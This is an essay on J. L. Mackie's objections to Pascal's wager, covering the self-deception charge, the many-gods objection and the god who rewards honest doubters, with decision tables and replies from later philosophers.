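# Mackie's many-gods and "professor's God" objections to Pascal's wager

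## Pascal's wager and Mackie's case against it

Pascal's wager is an argument that it makes sense to seek belief in God even when the evidence for God is weak. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician and philosopher, left it among the notes that editors published after his death as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had offered proofs that God exists. Pascal instead asked what a person stands to gain or lose by betting on God, and answered that the possible gain is infinite while the stake is finite.

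In *The miracle of theism*, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie (1982) gave Pascal's wager only a few pages, but philosophers still argue over his objections. His first and most basic objection was that anyone who follows Pascal's advice has to deceive himself. He then argued that Pascal's god and church are one option among many, and that a god might prefer honest doubters to people who talk themselves into belief for gain.

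### The argument and its table

Pascal starts from the premise that we can't know whether God exists. "Reason can decide nothing here," he writes, and he compares God's existence to a coin landing heads or tails at an infinite distance from us. Nor can anyone avoid betting, since a person who declines to bet on God goes without God just as surely as one who bets against him. Because the evidence can't settle the question and we must choose anyway, Pascal turns to the consequences of each choice.

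Wagering for God here means taking steps to come to believe in him, or committing to live as if he exists. Philosophers usually present the choice in a decision table, with the choices as rows, the ways the world might be as columns, and the value of each outcome in the cells. The table below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager*.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
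|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The infinity sign stands for salvation. The other three entries are finite: f₁ is the value of a devout life if God does not exist, f₂ the value of unbelief if God exists, and f₃ the value of a worldly life if God does not exist. The argument works with a finite f₂, though some interpreters think it should be minus infinity, to represent hell. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, keeps f₂ finite and interprets the table as describing a god who saves believers and annihilates everyone else.

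Getting from the table to a decision requires the concepts of credence and expected utility. A person's credence in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose a game costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. You are equally likely to end up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected utility of playing is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½), or fifty cents. The expected utility of not playing is zero. On the usual theory of rational choice, you should pick the option with the highest expected utility, so you should play.

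Now let *p* be someone's credence that God exists. Her two options come out as follows:

- Wager for God: (∞ × *p*) + f₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞
- Wager against God: f₂ × *p* + f₃ × (1 − *p*) = some finite number

Wagering for God has the higher expected value whether *p*, the probability that God exists, is a half or one in a billion, because an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite.

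The wager's reach depends on the prize being infinite. Suppose heaven were worth a million units of happiness, a wasted life of devotion were worth minus ten, and the remaining outcomes were worth zero. Wagering for God would then have the higher expected value only for people whose credence in God was above roughly one in 100,000, and a confident atheist could reasonably decline. A larger prize would lower that threshold, and an infinite prize lowers it to zero, so that any positive credence is enough. The argument still doesn't reach someone whose credence is exactly zero, since infinity times zero is zero on the standard convention, and she only has to compare how good a devout life and a worldly one are on earth. But a credence of zero means ruling God out as firmly as one rules out a contradiction, which is a strong claim, though some atheists do think the idea of God is contradictory.

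Pascal reached this general form in stages. He first treated the chances as even, a premise that the philosopher Ian Hacking called "monstrous", and then saw that the argument did not need even odds. He wrote that the bet would be right as long as the chances of losing were finite in number.

### Masses and holy water

Pascal anticipates a reader who accepts this argument but says he is so made that he cannot believe, and asks what he should do. Pascal answers that the passions must be the obstacle, because reason already favors the bet. He advises the reader to copy people who overcame the same difficulty and who began by acting as if they believed, "taking the holy water, having masses said". He promises that doing the same will naturally lead to belief. He adds that it will also make the reader a beast, the literal meaning of *vous abêtira*, which the usual English translation softens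 to "deaden your acuteness".

Stephen Davis, in *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*, reconstructs Pascal's advice as an indirect method for people who badly want to believe something that reason cannot settle. Instead of trying to believe by an act of will, they change what they do and whom they spend time with, and the belief grows over months or years. Davis finds some support in social psychology, where work on cognitive dissonance suggests that people who commit themselves to a claim in a small way, even by playing the part of someone who believes it, tend to shift their attitudes to match. Pascal may also have expected God's help, since he held that faith is a gift God puts into the heart.

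### What Mackie grants and what he denies

*The Miracle of Theism* is mostly about evidence. It examines the classic arguments for God (ontological, cosmological and design), arguments from morality and consciousness, and the problem of evil, and concludes that the case against theism outweighs the case for it. A late chapter, "Belief without Reason", discusses writers who thought faith could do without a case for theism, starting with Pascal on page 200 and followed by William James and Søren Kierkegaard. Mackie has therefore spent about two hundred pages reasoning about whether God exists before he considers Pascal's assumption that reason cannot settle the question.

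Mackie accepts that, given the table, a positive credence in God and the rule of maximizing expected utility, wagering for God is the rational choice. This arguably concedes too much, because other plans also have infinite expected utility, as Antony Duff pointed out in 1986 and Alan Hájek in 2003. Tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads gives half a chance of an infinite prize, which is still worth infinitely much. The same is true of going out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance of ending up a believer anyway. Wagering outright therefore has no higher expected utility than either plan. Defenders have since proposed ranking infinite prospects by their probability, which would repair the argument, but Mackie's objections do not depend on this flaw.

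Mackie also grants that people can bring themselves to believe. "Indirect voluntary belief is possible," he writes, so the masses and holy water may well work. But he denies Pascal's claim that this does no violence to reason. In the passage from page 202 that Davis quotes, Mackie describes the method as "playing tricks on oneself", using techniques that work on the passions and produce belief by non-rational means. Doing this on purpose "would be suppressing one's critical faculties". If the evidence puts the odds at *n* to one against God, with *n* some large number, then to cultivate belief is "deliberately to reject all rational principles of belief in uncertainty".

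Pascal could reply, as Mackie foresees, that the new believer has arrived at a deeper wisdom that his passions used to hide from him, and has not fooled himself. But whether belief in God is wisdom depends on whether there is a God, and Pascal is not entitled to assume there is one, because he began by saying that reason cannot tell us.

Page 203 adds two further objections, both aimed at the table and not at the method of acquiring belief.

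- **Rival churches.** Salvation might lie with the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Kali or Odin, and not with the Church of Rome.
- **Honest doubters.** There might be a god who looks more kindly on people who fit their beliefs to the evidence than on people who work on their own minds for the sake of a reward.

He also suggests that the rewards might differ from person to person. If God has already chosen whom to save, the chosen will get their infinite reward whatever they do, and no one else can get one. This is especially awkward for Pascal, who sympathized with the Jansenists, a Catholic movement that taught predestination.

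### Does following the advice mean deceiving oneself?

Davis thinks the self-deception charge rests on a misreading. He argues that Pascal never puts odds on God's existence and advises only on questions that reason cannot settle, so a case where the odds are *n* to one against is irrelevant. This reading fits the opening of Pascal's argument, but it fits less well with the more famous part, where the bet is supposed to be right however long the odds. Davis allows in a footnote that this passage may have misled Mackie, but Mackie does not seem to have misread it. If any credence above zero is enough, the argument applies even to someone who thinks the odds are a thousand to one against God's existence, and that person really would be training himself to believe something that is false according to his evidence. A defender can limit the wager to people for whom the evidence is evenly balanced,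 but this greatly weakens the wager as well as the charge.

A broader objection is that nobody should believe anything for the sake of a benefit. Davis responds with Pascal's claim that we have to bet. Suspending judgment until better evidence arrives is no use, Davis argues, when it has the same consequences as unbelief, and we can have no duty to do what is impossible in practice. That seems a decent defense of making the bet, but a weaker defense of the way of carrying it out. Davis thinks a would-be believer could read great theologians and talk at length with intelligent apologists, which look harmless, but also never question the religion's central claims, which is very nearly what Mackie meant by suppressing one's critical faculties. Davis does say that the wagerer can stay open to new evidence, and can admit to herself and everyone else that she does not believe yet and is hoping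 to learn how. A person who kept to that would not be lying to herself, but she would have less assurance that these steps would lead her to believe.

Alexander Pruss's *Epistemic rationality and Pascal's Wager* (2026) can help us work out how much less. Pruss used to be impressed by the worry about self-deception, which he states as a dilemma. If going to Mass produces belief by non-rational means, we shouldn't go for that purpose. If it produces belief by providing evidence, and we can already foresee that the evidence will favor God, then we should raise our credence today and skip the Mass. The second half of the dilemma has a gap. Although a rational person cannot expect her credence to rise on average, she can expect a better chance of its crossing the level at which she counts as believing.

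Suppose a woman's credence in God is 0.5, and she would count as a believer at 0.9. She thinks that if God exists, regular Mass has a 0.2 chance of strikingly transforming her life. Assume for simplicity that this could never happen without God. If she goes, she has a 0.1 chance of seeing the transformation and becoming certain that God exists. Otherwise, her credence falls to about 0.44, which matters little because she was not a believer anyway. Her average credence across the two outcomes is still 0.5. If she stays at home, she has hardly any chance of reaching 0.9. She therefore has a reason to go, and she can do so without deceiving herself.

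The same arithmetic limits the reply. Because the average of her possible future credences must equal her present credence, her chance of honestly reaching 0.9 cannot exceed her present credence divided by 0.9. For someone who starts at one in a thousand, that is about one chance in 900. By Pascal's reckoning, an infinite prize would make even this worth trying. But Pascal told his reader that the practice would naturally bring belief, and an honest search for evidence cannot guarantee that. Pruss doubts that Pascal had a search for evidence in mind, and he does not defend the non-rational methods that Pascal was probably recommending.

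In *Mackie on Pascal's Wager*, the Catholic philosopher Edward Feser (2025) offers another response, which is to question the doubts. He imagines someone who already thinks the arguments for Christianity are strong, though not conclusive. This person also finds the doctrine of original sin plausible. It holds that the human intellect and will are damaged, so that we see the truth less easily than we should and want it less. He may then suspect that his remaining doubts come from this damage rather than from weak evidence. Feser compares him to the mathematician John Nash as the film *A Beautiful Mind* portrays him. Nash keeps seeing people who are not there, has good reason to think they are delusions, and resolves to ignore them until they no longer influence him. In doing so he protects his critical faculties rather than suppressing them. Feser's near-believer likewise judges that he has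 little to lose and perhaps an infinite amount to gain, so he commits himself to religious life and lets the doubts fade.

The strength of the comparison with Nash depends on the kind of doubt. Some people have weighed the arguments and concluded in favor of Christianity, but still feel doubts that no particular argument prompts. Their doubts are like Nash's visions, and working on the feeling brings it into line with a judgment they have already made. Other doubts are themselves judgments about the evidence. If a man is unsure of the resurrection because the testimony seems weak to him, ignoring the doubt means ignoring the testimony, and Mackie's charge stands. Nash can also check his diagnosis by asking other people whether they see what he sees, whereas the near-believer learns that his intellect is damaged largely from the doctrine he is unsure about. He can therefore trust the diagnosis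 only about as much as he already trusts Christianity. If his credence in Christianity is 0.8, that may be enough reason to discount his doubts, but at 0.01 he has almost no reason to do so.

Feser accepts that the wager doesn't help a reader who finds religious belief no more of a live option than belief in elves or witches. He agrees with Mackie that it gives such a reader no reason to choose one religion over another, and that working up belief in one would be irrational. His reply helps someone whom argument has already almost convinced and who needs a push. He admits that this gives reason a larger role than Pascal would have allowed. It also gives up the wager's most striking claim, that a credence barely above zero is enough.

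## The many-gods objection and the replies to it

The French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager in one sentence: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Mackie made the same objection with a longer list of candidates, from the Anabaptists to the worshippers of Odin. Both men were attacking the "God does not exist" column of Pascal's table. That column rules out only Pascal's Catholic God, so other gods who offer infinite rewards could still exist. The many-gods objection is that the table needs a column for each of them too.

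Such gods are easy to invent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, James Cargile pointed out in 1966 that for every real number there might be a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. If each of these gods saves only his own devotees, Pascal's reasoning supports devotion to the god of 7 or the god of 7.01 as strongly as it supports going to Mass.

### Two gods, with and without hells

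The simplest version of the problem has two gods. In the table below, which follows Duncan, one god saves only Christians and the other saves only Muslims.

| | Christian-favoring god exists | Muslim-favoring god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | finite |

Let *c*, *m* and *n* be someone's credences in the three columns, all above zero. Her options come out as follows:

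- Choose Christianity: (∞ × *c*) + (finite × *m*) + (finite × *n*) = ∞
- Choose Islam: (finite × *c*) + (∞ × *m*) + (finite × *n*) = ∞
- Choose neither: some finite number

Diderot was right about this table, because Christianity and Islam have the same expected utility in it. This would be true even if her credence were 0.3 in one and 0.001 in the other. But the table doesn't help the atheist's case, because non-belief still has only finite expected utility. So far the objection has weakened Pascal's conclusion from "be a Catholic" to "have some religion", and some defenders are content with this "ecumenical" wager.

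The ecumenical wager has a weakness of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that an infinite reward need not come from a god at all. It might come from a supreme pleasure machine that works for everyone, whatever they believe. If the machine has any positive probability, non-belief has infinite expected utility as well. The same is true of a god who saves everybody. Duncan thinks a defender can answer that a Christian still has more ways to win, since she reaches heaven if the generous god exists and also if the Christian-favoring god does. That is a sensible answer, but it relies on one chance of infinity being better than another, and Pascal's arithmetic treats them all alike. (A god who saves only unbelievers is a harder case.)

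The calculations get worse once we add hells, because some expected utilities become undefined. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers consider a table in which each religion sends outsiders to infinite punishment. The Christian now has some chance of ∞ and some chance of −∞, so her expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which has no value. Infinity plus one is still infinity, so if we could subtract infinity from both sides of that equation, we would get 1 = 0. The Muslim's expected utility is undefined for the same reason, while the atheist, who goes to hell if either religion is true, gets −∞. Most people would still say that the atheist is worst off, but this doesn't follow from the rule of maximizing expected utility, which requires comparing values when only one of the three options has one.

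### Letting probability break the tie

The most popular reply is that a higher chance of an infinite good is worth more than a lower chance of it. George Schlesinger turned this into a principle in 1994, writing that when the expected utilities are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability".

Jackson, in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, uses a die to argue that probabilities still matter when the rewards are infinite. Pressing a red button gives you an infinite good unless the die lands on six, while pressing a green button gives it to you only if the die lands on six. Five-sixths of infinity and one-sixth of infinity are both infinity, so on the ordinary calculation you should be indifferent, and an extra dollar for pressing green should make green the better choice. But obviously you should press red. If so, someone who thinks Christianity is more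 likely than Islam has a reason to prefer Christianity, even though both offer heaven.

The die example is hard to dispute. But Schlesinger's principle is an addition to Pascal's argument, and anyone who adopts it needs to explain how to do the calculations, particularly when the options differ in more than probability.

The simplest repair is to make heaven's value finite but enormous. Duncan suggests 100 to the power of 100 to the power of 100, which is so large that earthly pleasures become irrelevant even at a credence of one in ten billion. With a finite prize, pressing red is worth five times as much as pressing green. Alan Hájek objected that God could always have offered a larger prize, so a perfect God would be settling for second best, and that rival sects could try to outbid each other. Duncan replies that the number only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good.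 If someone's credence is so low that the prize no longer outweighs everything else, we should pick a bigger number.

That reply protects the model, but a prize raised to outweigh each reader's doubts is no longer an estimate of what heaven is worth. Jeff Jordan, in *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998), also recommends a finite prize and accepts that the wager then no longer works for everyone who gives God any chance at all. His version should persuade agnostics and many atheists, but he expects it to fail with at least a third of the people whose credence in God is between zero and a half.

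Paul Bartha keeps the infinite prize by scoring every outcome relative to the best one, as Graham Oppy explains in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*. Salvation scores 1, and any finite outcome scores 0 because it is negligible by comparison. The expected score of a wager is then the probability that it leads to salvation, as Schlesinger wanted.

Bartha also proposed that people should use these scores to revise their credences repeatedly until the credences stabilise. Suppose the only candidates are a jealous god, who saves only his own followers, and a very nice god, who saves everyone. You start with a credence of 0.5 in each. Following the jealous god gets you to heaven in either case, so it scores 1, while following the nice god scores 0.5. The average score, weighted by your credences, is 0.75. You multiply each credence by its score divided by the average, which gives two-thirds for the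 jealous god and one-third for the nice one. Another round gives six-sevenths and one-seventh, and with further rounds the jealous god's share approaches 1. Since Pascal's god is a jealous god, Bartha took results like this as a partial vindication of the wager.

Bartha's procedure doesn't answer Diderot. If the candidates are two jealous gods with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, one round of revision moves them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and further rounds eventually give all the credence to whichever god the person already found more probable. Oppy raises a different worry about a "jealous cartel" of gods who each save anyone wagering on any member of the group. In his example, someone who starts with equal credence in a lone jealous god, two cartel members and two other gods ends up with all her credence in the cartel. Bartha's procedure also counts the rewards of following a god as a reason to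 think that the god exists, and Oppy doubts that they can ever be a good one.

Jackson and Rogers suggest a third repair, which does not change credences. They assume that heaven and hell last forever but contain only a finite amount of pleasure or pain at each moment. They then calculate the expected utility of each religion over a finite period and look at the ratio between the totals as that period grows without limit.

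In their worked example, a man named Peter chooses among eight worldviews. His credence is 0.5 in atheism, 0.2 in a universalism that saves everyone, 0.03 each in Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam, and 0.01 in Christianity. He splits the rest between Buddhism and a view loosely based on Plato, whose afterlives are long but finite in this simplified version. Every heaven is worth 10 units per period. Every hell is worth −10 units per period, except the Muslim and Christian hells, which are worth −20.

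Over a hundred years, atheism is the best choice by a wide margin. Over ten thousand years it is the worst, and over a hundred trillion years Buddhism is the best. In the limit, only the four exclusive religions with eternal afterlives score above the rest, because universalism benefits Peter equally whatever he believes. Islam scores 5, Mormonism and Hinduism 4, Christianity 3, and everything else 2, so Peter should become a Muslim. This result doesn't trouble Jackson and Rogers, because they set out to show only that infinite consequences deserve special attention.

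The example also shows that the severity of a religion's hell can break the tie, as well as its probability. Islam beats Mormonism and Hinduism, in which Peter has the same credence, because its hell is twice as bad. On the same figures, Christianity would overtake Islam if Peter came to think that its hell had a disutility of more than 80 units per period, even though he thinks Christianity only a third as likely to be true. So the bidding war that worried Hájek can return as a contest over whose hell is worse. Jackson and Rogers recognize that a religion promising enough pleasure could win even with almost no credence, which is one reason they assume that nobody can feel an infinite amount of pleasure or pain at once. But finite amounts can still be very large, so to rule out the bidding war they would need a fixed limit on what a person can enjoy or suffer.

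Despite these difficulties, Islam, Christianity and the rest no longer have to be equally good bets. This is enough to defeat the crudest form of the objection, in which a critic just invents another god with a credence above zero. But the defender still has to explain why the invented gods deserve less credence than his own.

### Tradition and simplicity

William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher and apologist, replies in *Pascal's Wager the Many Gods Objection* that gods such as Odin and Zeus are so improbable that we can safely ignore them. But Pascal's argument was supposed to work even for people who thought his own God wildly improbable, and they could ignore that God on the same grounds. A defender of the wager does better to keep such gods in the decision table and reject them because they are less probable than Pascal's God.

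Jordan thought we could ignore any theology without a living tradition behind it, just as we ignore the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge. His reason was that generations of inquirers have examined the traditional religions, but nobody has examined Cargile's gods. In *Pascal's wager revisited* he gives a cooked-up theology a credence of exactly zero if it has nothing in its favor beyond being logically possible, just as someone might give zero credence to the claim that she never had parents. He concedes that a clever bookmaker could offer such a person bets that seem fair but are certain to lose her money. He thinks the danger is acceptable because the bookmaker would have to be nearly omniscient.

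Both Saka and Lawrence Pasternack reject the appeal to tradition. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response* (2012), Pasternack objects that unbelievers, for whom Pascal was writing, have no reason to trust a religious tradition's approval of itself. He also questions how much earlier generations could have known. Aquinas may have been as intelligent as Newton, but Newton had learned from Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo. For centuries people in these traditions also believed that demons spread disease.

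Paul Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, attacks Jordan's restriction on epistemological and anthropological grounds. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Pascal's Wager about God*, he says that dismissing a religion for seeming bizarre is hard to distinguish from prejudice. His best counterexample there is a form of Buddhism without a god, in which people reach nirvana by clearing their minds and belief in God is one of the obstacles. Buddhism has a living tradition. If this version of it belongs in the decision table, appealing to tradition doesn't secure even the ecumenical wager.

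Tradition seems to count for something. Christianity has texts and purported witnesses, and the god of 7.01 has neither, so a reasonable person can give Christianity more credence. That doesn't justify giving the other god none. Islam also has texts, purported witnesses and many centuries of scholarship, so the appeal to tradition doesn't answer Diderot's objection that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal.

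In a 1989 paper, William Lycan and Schlesinger appealed instead to scientists' practice of preferring the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. They argued that the simplest god is an absolutely perfect one, since all the other traditional attributes follow from perfection. If a god has a favorite number, we have to ask why he prefers that one, and any answer makes the hypothesis more complicated and therefore less probable.

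Bradley Armour-Garb, in *Betting on God* (1999), argues that this strategy fails, though he thinks the many-gods problem has another solution. Saka also rejects it, for reasons like those he gives against Jordan. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that such arguments appeal mainly to people who are already theists. Someone who doubts that reality must have a perfect explanation has little reason to find a perfect god more probable than an impersonal route to nirvana.

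Even if we accept the preference for simplicity, its use is limited. It may well count against Cargile's gods, but Muslims also worship a perfect God, and perfection alone doesn't settle whether he saves Catholics, Muslims or both. Lycan and Schlesinger's argument is about God's nature, but the wager depends on the rule for getting into heaven.

### Conditions inside the wager

Some defenders of the wager try to shorten the list of rival religions without estimating probabilities. Feser says that Pascal can ignore any religion without eternal damnation, because rejecting it carries no infinite risk. He admits that this leaves more than one religion. His test also seems too strict. A god who gives believers eternal bliss and annihilates everyone else sends nobody to hell but still makes an infinite difference to us, and on one common reading he is the god in Pascal's own table. The relevant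 religions are those in which our choice makes an infinite difference, whether through heaven or hell. That list is longer than Feser's and includes both Christianity and Islam.

Pasternack wants conditions, acceptable to atheists as well, that a hypothesis about the afterlife must meet before anyone can wager on it. One is his stability constraint, which requires that if the hypothesis is true, everyone who makes the same choice gets the same result. A trickster such as the Norse god Loki fails this test because he might reward one devotee and turn away another on a whim, so we cannot calculate the value of betting on him.

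However, every entry in Loki's column is a question mark, because nobody knows what he would do with Christians either. Pasternack has given a good reason not to bet on a trickster, but the possibility that one exists could still affect the value of other bets. A defender could reply that we have no idea whom Loki would favor, so he gives us no reason to prefer one row to another. That sounds right to me as a judgment about probability, but Pasternack was hoping to avoid such judgments.

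His outcome-plurality constraint is more convincing. A wagerer should ignore any hypothesis on which everyone gets the same result whatever they choose. The obvious example is universalism, which has a long Christian history and was supported by Origen and Gregory of Nyssa. The universalist and the traditional Christian both go to heaven if universalism is true, but only the traditional Christian does if a traditional, exclusive Christianity is true, so a wagerer gains nothing by betting on universalism.

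Neither constraint excludes a god who reliably saves people who wear purple slippers indoors and damns everyone else. To exclude this god, Pasternack uses Kant's view that practical reason has to presuppose a universe in which happiness ultimately matches moral worth. He acknowledges that other accounts of practical reason compete with Kant's, and an atheist who prefers one of them need not accept this argument against the slipper god. More importantly, the exclusive forms of Christianity and Islam satisfy both the stability and outcome-plurality constraints, so Pasternack's method is better at ruling out gods that philosophers invent than at choosing between the religions people practice.

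### The need for evidence

That choice depends on probability, so the wager now needs evidence. Pascal said that reason could decide nothing about God's existence, but a reader choosing between Catholicism and Islam has to compare the historical and philosophical cases for each. If she finds the cases equally strong, and the heavens and hells equally extreme, the tie remains.

Pascal does compare Christianity with other religions elsewhere in the *Pensées*. As Jackson reads him, he first argues from evidence such as fulfilled prophecy that Christianity is the only live possibility among religions, and only then uses the wager to choose between Christianity and atheism. On this reading, Pascal already had an answer to Diderot's later objection that an imam could reason the same way. But that answer is only as good as the argument from prophecy, which the wager can't strengthen.

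James Franklin suggests that Pascal hardly needed the comparison, because the worldly Parisians he addressed around 1660 took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka replies that educated Frenchmen knew about Islam from the Crusades, about Greek and Roman paganism from the Renaissance, and about Protestantism from their own wars of religion. Franklin could answer that knowing about a religion is different from giving it any credence, but the wager would then be of little use to modern readers who haven't already ruled out Islam and Protestantism.

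Jackson thinks the wager is still useful even if the choice of religion depends on evidence. It ends with a practical conclusion, whereas an argument that God exists leaves open what we should do about it. The wager also lowers the standard that the evidence has to meet. Michael Rota's recent version requires at least a 50 percent chance that Christianity is true, but on Jackson's view, Christianity only needs to be more probable than any other religion that offers infinite goods. She suspects that many Western atheists already think that if any religion is true, Christianity is. If so, they would have reason to wager on it without changing any of their credences.

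Jackson's boldest claim is that atheism and agnosticism are irrational, assuming it is more likely that at least one traditional religion is true than that atheists go to heaven and theists go to hell. This assumption is too weak to support the claim, because a person has to pick one religion and can't add up the probabilities of them all. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.01 in each of ten exclusive religions and 0.05 in the scheme that favors atheists. The religions together come to 0.1, so Jackson's assumption holds, but any single religion offers a 1% chance of heaven and atheism offers 5%. Jackson needs the stronger assumption that the most probable religion is by itself more likely to be true than the scheme that favors atheists.

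## The god who rewards honest inquiry

Mackie gave a reason to take seriously a version of the god who saves atheists and excludes believers, even though the idea sounds contrived. He suggested on page 203 that a god might prefer "honest doubters", including atheists who fit their beliefs to the evidence, to "mercenary manipulators of their own understandings". Someone who takes holy water to talk himself into belief is a manipulator in this sense. Mackie compared the God that Pascal needs to a king so foolish and conceited that he enjoys "self-interested flattery".

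This objection threatens the wager more than the objection from rival religions does. Adding a god who favors Muslims to the table left non-belief with a finite expected utility, so an atheist still had a reason to choose some religion. A god who gives honest doubters eternal bliss adds an infinite utility to the unbeliever's row. She only has to admit that this god might exist, not believe that he does.

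Others had the idea before Mackie. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), which Randolph Feezell quotes at length, the skeptic Philo calls it absurd to credit God with "a restless appetite for applause". Philo says that if God did take offense at human folly, hardly anyone would merit his favor except a few "philosophical theists", and only skeptics who suspend judgment would be entitled to his compassion. Leslie Stephen turned a god of this kind against Pascal in an 1898 essay. Two years earlier, William James wrote that, in God's place, he would enjoy cutting wagerers off from their infinite reward. James's remark is weaker than Mackie's objection because a god who only turns wagerers away offers doubters nothing.

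### The professor's God and the skeptic-favoring god

In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Saka uses the informal label "the Professor's God" for a god who rewards honest inquiry and belief proportioned to evidence, but not belief induced for gain. He cites Mackie and Michael Martin for the idea. Duncan's skeptic-favoring god is a narrower idea, since that god saves all non-theists and nobody else. The two gods would treat the following people differently.

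| | Professor's God | Skeptic-favoring god |
|---|---|---|
| Anna believes in God on good evidence | may save her | annihilates her |
| Ben talks himself into belief by wagering | does not save him | annihilates him |
| Clara withholds belief because she finds the evidence weak | may save her | saves her |

The skeptic-favoring god and the professor's God also disagree about Dan, who has never thought about religion. The skeptic-favoring god saves Dan because he is a non-theist, but Dan has done nothing that the professor's God rewards. Philo's deity is closer to the professor's God because it approves of some theists.

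### The ambitious version and the modest one

Duncan uses the skeptic-favoring god, whose simple rule makes the arithmetic easy. The version of the objection he calls ambitious uses Pascal's own reasoning against the wager. If the skeptic-favoring god has any credence above zero, non-belief has infinite expected utility, just as Christian belief does, so Pascal's calculation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

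Duncan thinks the ambitious version fails because a higher chance of an infinite prize is worth more than a lower one, which is also why Jackson's red button is a better choice than the green one. An unbeliever therefore has to show that the skeptic-favoring god is at least as probable as the Christian God.

The modest version is meant to do that, using Duncan's enormous finite prize, *H*, in place of infinity. Let *pc* be someone's credence in a Christian-favoring god and *ps* her credence in a skeptic-favoring one. The Muslim-favoring god makes only a finite difference to the choice between Christianity and non-belief, so we can include that difference in the finite terms.

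- Choose Christianity: (*H* × *pc*) + something finite
- Choose non-belief: (*H* × *ps*) + something finite

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *H* × (*pc* − *ps*), plus a finite remainder that reflects how the two lives compare on earth. Because *H* is so large, the remainder matters only if the two credences are nearly equal. Otherwise, Christianity is the better bet if *pc* is larger, and non-belief if *ps* is larger.

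Duncan gives the example of a *pc* of 0.00002 and a *ps* of 0.00001. If *H* is a trillion and a happy life on earth is worth a thousand, Christianity comes out ahead by 0.00001 × 1 trillion, or ten million units. The wager then works much as Pascal hoped, even on someone who gives Christianity's god two chances in 100,000. If we swap the two credences, Christianity falls behind by ten million units. That person would still think both gods wildly improbable, but changing each credence by one chance in 100,000 has reversed the advice.

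### Scripture against moral plausibility

Duncan argues that nobody can tell which credence should be larger. He first gives a reason to lower both. Each god excludes people from salvation because of beliefs he considers morally innocent. Eternal torment for an innocent belief would be plainly unjust. Annihilation is milder, but it still deprives someone of an incomparable good on arbitrary grounds, and Duncan doesn't think a morally perfect being would do that.

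If Duncan is right, a perfect god who excludes people in this way may be a contradiction in terms. He still gives such gods some credence, because his argument could contain a mistake. He compares this to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, but a mathematician without a proof shouldn't be certain of it. Duncan's credence in each god is at most a small fraction of 1 percent.

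Within that narrow range, the Christian-favoring god has an advantage because the New Testament purports to testify to him and no scripture testifies to his rival. Duncan considers this extremely weak evidence at best. He says the Gospels are inconsistent with one another and were written decades after the events by people who were not eyewitnesses, and he points to the competing miracle claims of other religions. But once *H* multiplies the difference, even extremely weak evidence is enough to make Christianity the better bet, so he needs something to offset it.

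Duncan starts from the wager's own premise that the evidence for God is insufficient. If so, Clara is reasoning well when she withholds belief, and a god who saves people like her at least rewards a virtue. Duncan thinks a perfect being would neither provide too little evidence for Christianity and then make salvation depend on believing it, nor provide too little evidence for his own existence and then make salvation depend on respecting that lack. But he finds the first more preposterous. So moral plausibility supports the skeptic-favoring god, while scripture supports the Christian one. Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh these considerations precisely enough to detect a difference of, say, 0.001 percent.

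The moral half of this argument suits the professor's God better than the god Duncan uses. The skeptic-favoring god saves Dan, who has shown no intellectual virtue, and annihilates Anna, who followed her evidence. Duncan can reply that the wager assumes nobody has good enough evidence, which rules out cases like Anna's. But people have different evidence, and a god who judged them by how they handled it would be less arbitrary than one who judged only their conclusions. Replacing Duncan's god with the professor's God doesn't rescue the wager, because Ben loses under both.

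Some Christians deny that the doubter is innocent. Duncan quotes Craig's claim that nobody fails to become a Christian for lack of arguments, and that the unbeliever "loves darkness rather than light". Reasons to Believe's *Blaise's Best Bet, Part 6* likewise answers the question about honest skeptics by blaming the hardness of their hearts. Duncan calls Craig's generalization grossly unfair and points out that it can't help the wager, because Pascal would not need a bet if God had supplied ample evidence.

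Another possible defense is that Christians are better people on average, so a god who favors them also rewards virtue. Duncan doubts the factual claim. Even if it were true, he adds, it would show at most that serious vice is imprudent, and unbelievers can avoid vice in other ways. *Reversing Pascal* goes further and argues that a religious life increases the risk of hypocrisy and self-deception. If God cares deeply about conduct, it says, he would punish religious wrongdoers more than secular ones, which would make the secular side the better bet.

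### Is salvation a gift?

Philip Quinn defended the Christian-favoring god without insulting the doubter. He agreed that no finite being deserves infinite punishment, but added that no finite being deserves infinite reward either. Salvation is therefore an undeserved gift, and people who don't receive it have no grounds for calling God unjust.

If Quinn is right that a god may give salvation to whomever he likes, neither god is doing anything wrong, and the skeptic-favoring god loses his moral advantage. The small advantage Christianity gets from scripture would then decide the matter in its favor.

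Duncan replies with the example of a teacher who hands out Halloween candy. None of the children deserves any, and she could have kept it all. But if she leaves out just one child, for having red hair, she treats that child unfairly. A giver who owes nobody anything can still be wrong to distribute gifts on arbitrary grounds.

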